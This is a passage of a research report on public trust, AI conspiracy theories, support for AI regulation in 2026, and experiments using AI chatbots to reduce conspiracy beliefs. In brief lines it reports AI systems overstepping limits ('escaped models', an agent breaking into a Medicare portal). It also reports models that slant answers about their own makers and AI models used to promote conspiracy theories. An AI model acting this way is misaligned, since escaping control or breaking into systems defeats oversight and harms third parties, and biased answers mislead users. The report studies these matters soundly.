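Distrust of companies therefore goes with more support for rules, and distrust of government with less, as one would expect. But the same people tend to distrust both. Trust in government correlated at 0.50 with trust in companies and at 0.39 with trust in the technology. Someone who trusts the government more than average will therefore usually trust the companies and the technology more too, which reduces their support for slowing AI. Ignoring the demographic adjustments, the overall correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI should be about

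0.23 − (0.50 × 0.27) − (0.39 × 0.37) ≈ −0.05,

which is the size of the correlation Bullock and colleagues report. In practice, people who distrust the government want to slow AI about as much as everyone else.

The model also predicts that someone one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust would be 0.41 standard deviations above average in support for slowing AI (0.27 + 0.37 − 0.23). General suspicion would then increase support for rules, because distrust of AI and its makers raises support more than distrust of the regulator lowers it.

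This is only a correlation, and it dates from before presidents began discussing AI safety in speeches. Two of the three questions about trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the result may partly mean that people want regulation more when they think it's feasible.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found no significant association between support for AI regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. That question is broader than one about slowing or banning AI, and even someone who trusts the companies might agree with it.

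### Perceived danger

In both studies, people who saw AI as dangerous wanted more regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people who perceived one standard deviation more risk showed 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. Most of the associations with trust shrank when perceived risk was added to the model. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 83% of Americans who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

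Conspiracy theories may affect support for AI rules mainly by changing how dangerous AI seems. The theories about surveillance and deliberate job destruction make it seem more dangerous, while the hoax theory makes it seem harmless and so removes people's best reason for wanting rules.

People more inclined to believe in conspiracies tend to have more negative attitudes to AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, found this when they gave 298 people a 12-item questionnaire they had developed on attitudes to AI, along with several personality tests. They didn't ask about support for rules, and their result doesn't show whether conspiracy-minded people want more regulation. Suppose conspiracy mentality correlates at 0.3 with a negative view of AI, and a negative view correlates at 0.5 with support for rules. The correlation between conspiracy mentality and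 support for rules could still be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.98, so researchers would have to measure it directly.

Polls so far show little sign that the hoax theory has turned the public against regulation. In two October polls taken after Trump's posts, more than 60% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Only 12% of all respondents to Navigator's poll wanted less, and some of them presumably dislike regulation in general. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in a third October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties said it was important for the government to keep AI under human control.

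These polls can't show what Republicans would have said if Trump had stayed silent. Their support for regulation might have risen even further after the summer's news about OpenAI's escaped models.

### Do people who fear for their jobs want more rules?

In early 2026, 41% of employed Americans told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The published results don't show whether those people wanted more regulation than others. They do allow a rough comparison between groups, using the answers of all adults, including those who don't work:

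| Group, February–March 2026 | Worried about losing job or hours to AI | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 77% |
| Independents | 30% | 61% |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% |
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| Aged 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| Aged 65 and over | 8% | 73% |

Job worry and demand for regulation rise together across the parties, but the relationship reverses across age groups. People aged 30 to 49 worried most about their work and were the least likely to say the government had done too little, while people over 65, most of whom don't work, worried least and were the most likely to say so. Within each age group, the worried may still want more regulation than the unworried, but job fear isn't the main reason Americans want it.

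Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found no significant link between people's occupation and their support for regulation. They think concern about job losses may be widely shared rather than concentrated in certain occupations. That would fit the Associated Press poll, in which about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops.

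Experiments suggest that news of job losses raises demand for rules, at least for a while. Bullock and colleagues cite a study by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement similarly raised demand for political intervention, but the effect had disappeared two months later. Navigator found that 49% of economically anxious people were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of the economically confident, but it doesn't report whether the anxious group wanted more regulation.

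None of this suggests that job fear turns people against AI rules. Job fear could still weaken their trust in democracy, as Granulo and colleagues found, and people could come to feel that the rules have nothing to do with them. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, reported in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, including 49% who felt they had none.

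### Climate change as a hoax

Climate change is the closest precedent for the hoax theory, and Trump makes the comparison. *The Social Consequences of Conspiracism* (Jolley and Douglas, 2014) reports an experiment in which 214 people read an article supporting conspiracy theories about climate change, an article refuting them, or nothing on the subject. Those who read the supporting article were less willing to reduce their carbon footprint than the other two groups. They also felt more powerless, uncertain and disillusioned, and these feelings statistically accounted for their lower willingness.

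Sander van der Linden (2015) ran an experiment with 316 Americans for *The Conspiracy-Effect*. Those who watched a short video presenting global warming as a swindle were less likely to sign a petition to help reduce it and less likely to think scientists agreed on its cause.

Both experiments measured reactions within minutes, so they don't show that the effect lasts. The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, since someone who thinks a danger is invented has no reason to pay to prevent it, but its size may differ. Climate policy can raise what people pay for petrol and heating, which gives them a motive to believe it is unnecessary. AI safety rules mostly cost AI companies money, so ordinary people have less motive to believe the rules are unnecessary. Americans had also argued about climate change along party lines for decades, whereas majorities in both parties still want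 AI regulation.

### Vaccines and a real plot

Jolley and Douglas describe a similar experiment in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* (2014). They asked 188 people to imagine having a child who could be vaccinated against a made-up disease. People who had read material supporting anti-vaccine conspiracy theories were less willing to vaccinate the child than those who had read a refutation or nothing.

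The best evidence on actual vaccinations comes from a real conspiracy. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the story in propaganda against all vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared how vaccination rates changed in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties, whose voters were probably more receptive to the Taliban's message. Vaccination rates fell by a further 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support.

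The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the revelation from that of the propaganda, and both may have been necessary. It shows that one real deception can discredit an entire public service, including people who had no part in it. If investigators proved that an AI company had secretly written a regulator's rules, people might similarly stop believing honest regulators, and politicians who already opposed regulation could cite the case. A leaked draft bill like Anthropic's is a much milder case, because Congress hadn't adopted it.

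But distrust would damage AI regulation more slowly than it damages a vaccination campaign, which fails if enough parents don't vaccinate their children. An AI company has to obey a law whether or not the public believes in it, so the damage would come through elections, juries and legislators who no longer see a reason to defend the regulator. The closest equivalent to refusing a vaccine might be an employee who sees something dangerous at an AI company and doesn't report it because they assume the company controls the regulator.

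### Masts on fire

In spring 2020, a false theory linked 5G mobile networks to COVID-19, and people in Britain began setting fire to phone masts. The industry had counted 77 arson attacks by early May. Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons Ablaze*, surveyed 601 people in the UK. Those who believed the theory more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were more likely to see violence as a justified response and to say they might take part in it. These links were strongest among the most paranoid participants. Because participants were surveyed only once, it is possible that anger drew people to the theory. Hardly any of them can have burned a mast, so the results are about attitudes and stated intentions rather than actual arson.

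Unlike opinion, violence can do a lot of damage even when very few people take part. If ten million people believed a theory and one in 100,000 of them acted on it, there would be 100 attacks, but a poll of 1,000 people would probably include none of the attackers. Average support for AI rules is therefore a poor guide to how safe AI companies' staff are. The comparison with masts also holds up well physically, because data centers are likewise visible, fixed targets for anger at something people can't otherwise reach.

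### Attacks on AI targets

Violence over AI had begun by 2026. US prosecutors said that on 10 April a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. They said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing AI executives. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a new data center, leaving a note that read "No data centers".

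Neither case is good evidence that conspiracy theories cause violence against AI targets. If the prosecutors are right, the man accused of attacking Altman's home feared a danger that Altman has publicly warned about. The writer of the Indianapolis note made clear what they opposed but not why, and the motive could have been electricity bills, jobs, noise or belief in a plot. Yeung was right in 2023 to expect violence, but these attacks don't confirm his idea that conspiracy theories would cause it.

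### Opposition to data centers

Most opponents of data centers are peaceful, and their number has grown quickly. Annenberg found that the share of people who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in the late winter of 2026 to 61% in June and July. The increase was just as large among the 1,241 people who took both surveys, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain it. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Over the same months, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, so people can come to oppose local data centers without changing their views on AI regulation.

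Trump said in September that a conspiracy was working against data centers. The investor Mark Cuban offers a simpler explanation, that data centers "have become a proxy for the hate towards AI" and the wealth it concentrates. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, reports the remark but isn't sure that the public cares as little about electricity prices, water and pollution as Cuban implies. In Annenberg's surveys, 38% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 48% expected one on the environment. These concerns are sufficient reasons to oppose a nearby data center, and resentment of AI may well add to them, so the opposition can be explained without a conspiracy.

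### What politicians did in 2026

By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals to regulate advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but only one Republican backs it.

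On 29 September, Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks before the signing and rejected global control of AI at the United Nations one week before it.

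Public belief in the hoax theory, as distinct from politicians' use of it, probably doesn't explain the absence of a law, because public support didn't fall before politicians abandoned regulation. The theory also probably didn't change Trump's own mind, but gave him a new justification for a position he already held. Basu describes the September posts as an escalation of the administration's long-standing opposition to AI regulation, and thinks Trump has favoured rapid AI development from the start.

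The accord shows that the rhetoric didn't fully determine his policy either. A president who really thought AI safety was a plot against America would have little reason to ask companies for safety teams and auditors. Perhaps he wanted to reassure voters or make a binding law seem unnecessary. In the Associated Press poll a week later, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

Calling the danger a hoax can still matter even if it persuades nobody new. It gives Republican legislators who are undecided about a bill a reason to stay loyal, and makes it awkward for those who favour one to say so. Republicans in office can also ignore majority opinion at little risk as long as few people vote on the issue. In October, 21% of Americans told Navigator that AI should be among the top five priorities for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. But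 the figure for AI was just 7% the previous December, and if it keeps rising at a similar rate, calling the danger a hoax will become a much riskier way to oppose a popular law.

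## Correcting and forestalling false beliefs

Researchers have tried to counter false conspiracy theories both by answering people who already believe them and by preparing people who haven't heard them yet. The best results so far come from conversations in which an AI model responds to a believer's own reasons. No published experiment appears to have tested such conversations on theories about AI companies or AI safety.

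### How a debunking dialogue works

Take a worker who believes that AI companies are destroying jobs to make people dependent on the state. In the procedure that Costello and colleagues used in 2024, the conversation would go like this:

1. The worker describes the theory and what convinced them, perhaps one executive's prediction of mass layoffs and another's support for basic income.
2. An AI model restates the theory in one sentence.
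3. The worker rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain.
4. The model, which has the worker's reasons and rating, argues against the theory for three rounds and answers those reasons.
5. The worker rates the same sentence again.

The 2,190 participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They talked to an AI for about eight minutes on average, either about their theory, which the AI tried to debunk, or, in a control group, about something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Debunking reduced belief by about a fifth. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. In the first, 27% of the debunking group ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing their theory. The group's belief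 had not risen significantly two months later.

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages as true and the other as misleading. The effect was larger among people who trusted institutions and AI, so it could be smaller among workers in precarious circumstances, who tend to distrust authorities. But even for people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated reductions ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

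### Facts do most of the work

The AI might persuade people because it has good evidence, because they think a computer is neutral, or because it is patient and polite. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations on 1,290 people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
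| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| The AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so apparent neutrality or politeness may still help a little.

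In a second experiment, with 903 people, some participants received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Relative to the unrelated chat, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. This is encouraging because a newspaper or trade union could answer people's questions in writing much more easily than it could hold thousands of conversations.

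In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, and the reduction in conspiracy beliefs didn't differ significantly between the groups. A knowledgeable person might therefore do as well as an AI, although few people could answer so many different claims from memory.

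### Old prejudices and new events

Facts can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory even when it is part of a deep prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after a debunking conversation than after a conversation about working from home. A third group read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. Their belief fell by about 4 points more than that of the group that discussed working from home, so evidence accounted for most of the debunking conversation's effect. The debunking conversations reduced belief less among the most antisemitic participants.

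People also had very different reasons for believing the same theory. Among the 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. A leaflet answering the ten most common claims would have left most of the claims unanswered.

Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the original effect remained about a month later. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 study, where belief hardly changed in two months. The durability for a theory about AI could be anywhere in that range, or worse, since people would keep seeing news that seemed to confirm the theory.

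New theories pose a different problem because few facts may be known yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Conversations with a language model reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases compared with an unrelated chat. They also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after Kirk's death.

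When little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI argued less from facts and more often stressed how much was still unknown. It also asked people to distinguish a lack of transparency from a deliberate cover-up. This case is probably the closest parallel to theories about AI, since nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will eliminate and companies keep much of their work confidential.

Lower conspiracy belief didn't always bring more trust. After the Trump shooting, the conversations had no significant effect on trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet. After Kirk's death, they raised this trust by about 5 points compared with an unrelated chat, but not significantly more than the list of facts did. Persuading someone that AI companies aren't plotting to make people dependent might therefore do little for their trust in the government's AI rules,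 though no debunking experiment has tested this.

### Questions without facts

An AI could also ask people about their reasons and doubts without giving them new information. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a survey of 2,036 Americans. Belief in conspiracy theories fell after the conversation, but not significantly more than when people wrote down their reasons or their reservations. Belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by about as much.

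This is weak evidence that the chatbot worked. There was no untreated group, and everyone started with a fairly high rating, so some ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The method also had no significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded third of participants. In the 2024 experiments with facts, by contrast, belief fell by about 9 points even among the most conspiracy-minded tenth. Questions may make people less sure of everything they half believe without giving them a reason to drop a particular claim, as facts do.

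### AI can also persuade people that a plot is real

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who started out unsure about a conspiracy theory. It found that AI models could also raise belief in the theory, about as much as they could lower it. Participants found the AI more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy than when it argued against one.

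A later correction more than reversed the increase. Requiring the AI to use only truthful arguments cut the increase by about two-thirds, and one recent model almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. As the remaining third suggests, someone can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. For example, a campaign to convince workers that AI safety is a foreign plot could list real donors and meetings and leave out everything else.

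These results weaken any hope that AI will make the public better informed simply because true claims are easier to defend. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions has a lot of influence over the outcome.

### Other methods

Before these experiments, the evidence on changing conspiracy beliefs was discouraging. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, by O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Only half of the methods produced a significant change, according to Silicon Republic's *Most methods to tackle conspiracy beliefs don't work, study finds*, and ordinary counterarguments had small or very small effects. Scimex's *How can you counteract a conspiracy theorist's beliefs?* reports that prevention worked best and counterarguments after exposure worked worst.

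A larger review, Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 people and found an average effect of *g* = 0.16. (*g* is *d* with a correction for small samples.) At that size, about 56% of people who received the intervention would end up less conspiratorial than the average person who didn't. Checking specific claims and tailoring the content to the belief could raise the effect above 0.3. But 82% of the studies were at high risk of bias, and few looked at long-term effects.

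The AI conversations of 2024 had effects of *d* = 1.15 and 0.79, five to seven times the average in Stasielowicz's review. Part of the difference arises because *d* is the change in ratings divided by their standard deviation. Everyone in those experiments started at 50 or above, so their ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of only about 16 points in the second experiment (12.3 / 0.79). Ratings on a standard question about the Trump shooting had a standard deviation of about 26 points, which would make a fall of 12.3 points a *d* of a little under 0.5. That is still about three times the review's average.

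Prebunking, which psychologists also call inoculation, is meant to reach people before they encounter false claims. It often uses a short video or an online game to teach them to recognise manipulative techniques, such as emotional language. Most of the research measures how people judge news rather than whether they believe conspiracy theories, so it is only indirectly relevant here.

The protection also seems to wear off. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes it as modest and quick to fade, relatively speaking, without reinforcement. People may not use what they have learned, either. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) notes that inoculated people recognise manipulative techniques when tested, but reports only limited effects when people were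 scrolling through a feed.

### Better judgement or more doubt

Prebunking can make people reject more false news without making them any better at recognising it. Suppose someone sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After watching a prebunking video, they believe only 22 of the false ones. If they still believe 70 of the true ones, they have become better at telling true from false. But if they now believe only 50, they have just become more suspicious of all news. A study that counted only the false headlines would show the same result in both cases.

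Signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes or no, can distinguish these outcomes. Unfortunately, two large reviews that used it disagree:

| Review | Experiments | Participants | Better at telling true from false? | More inclined to call everything false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 | 37,025 | Yes | No |
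| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 | 30,530 | No | Yes |

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, looked only at inoculation, through games and videos. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also included methods such as media literacy training. This may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the second review reached its negative conclusion about inoculation too. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a newer test of a popular inoculation game, found that the game didn't help people in India distinguish true from false headlines. Prebunking makes people reject more false news, but it is still unclear whether it improves their judgement.

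More doubt matters because people aren't generally gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Other popular methods may make people doubt true news even more. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

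This side effect would be especially harmful for AI, because some alarming stories about it are true and the public needs to believe them. An Australian who had learned to distrust dramatic claims about AI companies might have dismissed the accurate report that an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal. Answering specific false claims seems safer than warning people about AI misinformation in general, though fact-checks can evidently have side effects too.

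### Why a company's chatbot is a poor messenger

An AI company's chatbot may not be impartial when answering conspiracy theories about the company, though using it for this would be cheap and easy. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from some of the companies, but not all, downplayed their own makers' controversies. The bias was too subtle to notice in normal use and showed up only in statistical tests on many answers.

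*Value Leakage* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Models estimated the probability that the present type of AI would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most kinds of work). Some versions of the question named a company. Some of Anthropic's models gave a higher probability when the company was Anthropic. Two of OpenAI's models didn't favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave a lower probability when the company was Google.

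A worker who asks a chatbot whether its maker secretly wrote an AI law can't tell from one answer whether the chatbot is biased. David Rand, who helped develop debunking dialogues, adds in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that commercial chatbots tend to give answers users like, and that someone could instruct them not to be entirely accurate or neutral.

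Even an honest chatbot will persuade fewer people if they think it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was 28% less effective at correcting participants' beliefs when they read short messages suggesting that it was biased towards the opposing party. A reduction of 12 points would shrink to about 9. This is compatible with the finding that people can know an AI is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. The *Just the Facts* experiment was too small to rule out a loss of 28%, and knowing that someone wants to persuade you is different from thinking they are on the other side.

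People are likely to be most suspicious of a correction when it comes from the party they accuse. Rabb and colleagues worry that people might see debunking as part of the plot, which would reinforce the theory. Someone could easily react this way if OpenAI's chatbot told them that OpenAI wasn't plotting against them. Public warnings about AI could add to this suspicion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a message warning people that AI models can present one side of an issue and have motives beyond accuracy. The warning is sensible, but it might also make people resist an accurate correction.

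A university, library or trade union would probably be a better messenger, provided AI companies don't pay for the work. It could publish the instructions it gave the model and link to documents that readers can check. It could also compare answers from several companies' models, although a rival's model might have its own biases. Since facts seem to matter more than conversation, it could use AI only to find the evidence and have a person write the reply.

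People also have to be willing to have these conversations. The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and in 2024 Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. A worker who has just lost their job may be even less willing.

### Conceding what is true

Many theories about AI combine a true claim with a false one. A good reply to the worker who believes in the dependence plot would admit that executives have predicted large job losses and that their companies lobby on how they are regulated, and then explain why neither is evidence of a plan to create dependence. A reply to someone who thinks AI risk is a hoax could admit that a few rich donors fund much of the safety movement, and then explain why this doesn't mean the danger is made up.

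The best reason to make these admissions is that they are true. Some conspiracy theories are true as well. In the 2024 experiments, about 1.2% of participants, or roughly 26 people, named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had instructions to argue against whatever they believed, but their belief didn't fall. That is reassuring, because talking them out of a true belief would have done harm, though the sample was small.

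Admitting what is true or unknown may also make a correction more credible. Unpersuaded participants in the *Just the Facts* experiments complained of too little evidence and a lack of objectivity. A worker who has read about Anthropic's leaked bill will probably not trust a reply that denies AI companies try to influence legislation. The conversations about the Trump shooting reduced belief in conspiracy theories even though the AI often had to admit how little anyone knew.

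None of these experiments directly compared a correction that conceded true points with one that didn't, so it isn't certain that concessions persuade more people. Biddlestone (2025) tried a related approach, pointing people who already believed conspiracy theories to more plausible plots. This increased their belief in the plausible plots but didn't reduce their specific conspiracy beliefs. People with fewer of those specific beliefs tended to accept the plausible plots more.

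### Ridicule and blanket dismissal

The evidence on ridicule is mixed. O'Mahony and colleagues' review found it ineffective, and in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026), Stasielowicz says it tends to work less well than checking specific claims. But *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 813 Hungarians in which ridicule and rational arguments both reduced belief, while appeals to empathy with the people accused had no effect.

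A better reason to avoid ridicule is that it could further isolate people who believe conspiracy theories, leaving them with fewer people around them who disagree. *The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories* reports that people judge conspiracy believers harshly and are less willing to have contact with them. Ridicule is also a particularly bad way to treat someone whose suspicion began with a reasonable fear of losing their job.

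Calling something a conspiracy theory is a milder kind of dismissal, and it achieves little. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* cites experiments in which the label alone didn't reduce belief, and found that many online commenters saw the term as a slur used to marginalise dissent. Similarly, the warning label in the experiment on antisemitic theories had only a small effect.

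A dismissed claim can also turn out to be true. If a government called every complaint about AI lobbying a conspiracy theory and a leak then confirmed one, people would have good reason to doubt its next denial, even if it were accurate. Stasielowicz advises institutions to document what the evidence does and doesn't support, and warns that some interventions seem to strengthen conspiracy beliefs. When an institution can't yet answer an accusation, it would do better to say what it knows and when it expects to know more.

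## Giving people protection and a say

Talking a worker out of a conspiracy theory doesn't make the worker's job more secure. If insecurity or well-founded distrust made the theory attractive, another one may replace it. Officials and companies could instead try to change how people see AI's effect on work, protect their incomes, give them a say, or let outsiders check what AI developers do. The evidence for these responses is less direct than for debunking, because much of it concerns imaginary countries, or trust in AI rather than in government.

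### Telling people that the future is open

Granulo and colleagues' experiments suggest that expecting AI to destroy jobs can lower trust in democracy. In a press release from LMU, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". The researchers did not test this message. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* compared a text about AI replacing workers with one about AI creating jobs. According to the summary in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, communicating the message can counteract the loss of trust. Granulo makes a more careful claim there, that people's beliefs about AI and jobs "could be changed".

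Battiston and colleagues came closer to testing this with one of their fictitious politicians, who called AI's effects uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. People who read this statement were 4.0 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene than people who read nothing, but 3.5 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements mainly discouraged people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Perhaps they thought the politician was already dealing with the problem, or that the problem was too uncertain to justify signing. A message meant to make people feel they can shape AI's future could therefore leave some of them less inclined to try. But this politician described only what he or she would do, so a real invitation to take part might work better.

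Another approach is to stress that people design and run AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that explaining human involvement at every stage made people less likely to think AI can function without humans. The evidence includes survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) dates these experiments to between July 2022 and March 2023. They were designed to improve understanding of AI and raise support for policies against its harms, so they didn't test conspiracy belief or trust in government.

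Giving people some control over AI may reduce conspiracy belief. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, participants were less suspicious of an app described as needing its users' instructions than of one described as acting alone. But that finding concerns control by users, and telling anxious workers that developers and executives control AI at every stage might only give them specific people to suspect.

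The message can also reassure people too much. In focus groups and interviews, participants who feared that AI would take over seemed calmer after reading that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success, but software doesn't need to be conscious to do damage. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was researching medical spending.

### News about AI

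Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested whether news about AI affects trust differently from other science news. In March and April 2024, 1,491 Americans read three short texts, either all about AI or all about other research, and rated how far they trusted each advance. Trust in the AI advances was lower in all three fields:

| Field | AI news | Other science news | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
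|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic partners | Brain chemicals in romantic love | −1.22 |

Every participant read some news, so the experiment can't show whether the AI texts raised or lowered trust. The paired texts also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. A reader can dislike the idea of a chatbot girlfriend without distrusting AI, and oxytocin is unlikely to provoke a similar reaction.

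The most useful result for anyone planning a campaign may be how much the fields differed. Of the measured reasons for the gap, fear mattered most in linguistics, lack of excitement in medicine, and doubt about the benefit to humanity in dating. Differences in how well people thought they understood the advance explained almost none of the gap in medicine. A single reassuring message about "AI" would probably miss most people's reasons for distrusting a particular use of it. Nikolova and Angrisani asked about trust in the advances themselves, and their texts weren't about job losses, so the result is weak evidence about trust in government.

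### Protection people can see

Natural disasters offer a closer parallel to job loss than dating chatbots do, because people can't prevent them and depend on the state for help. In *Conspiracy! Why lack of capacity will make one believe just about anything*, Zhao, van Prooijen and Spadaro describe data from 47,816 people in 67 countries, where conspiracy beliefs were stronger if natural hazards were more frequent. Zhao reports in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, that these beliefs were also stronger in countries with less capacity to cope with disasters. Such countries tend to have other problems, such as poverty and corruption, so this comparison alone can't show that better preparation reduces conspiracy beliefs.

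Two experiments tested the idea in imaginary societies. The first, with 400 people, varied only the risk of disaster. Live Science's *Conspiracy theory that Hurricane Milton was 'engineered' explained by psychologists* appears to describe this experiment. Half the participants read that disasters might soon strike a country called Nebuloria, and the other half read that disasters were rare there. Those who expected disasters were more likely to agree, for example, that the trails behind Nebuloria's planes were evidence of weather manipulation.

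The second experiment, with 451 people, also varied how well the society could cope. Danger increased conspiracy belief mainly when the society could cope poorly. When it could cope well, conspiracy belief was about as low in the dangerous society as in the safe one. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026) concludes that confidence in the government's ability to handle disasters can weaken the effect of risk, and that visible preparation and effective protection can help reduce conspiracy thinking.

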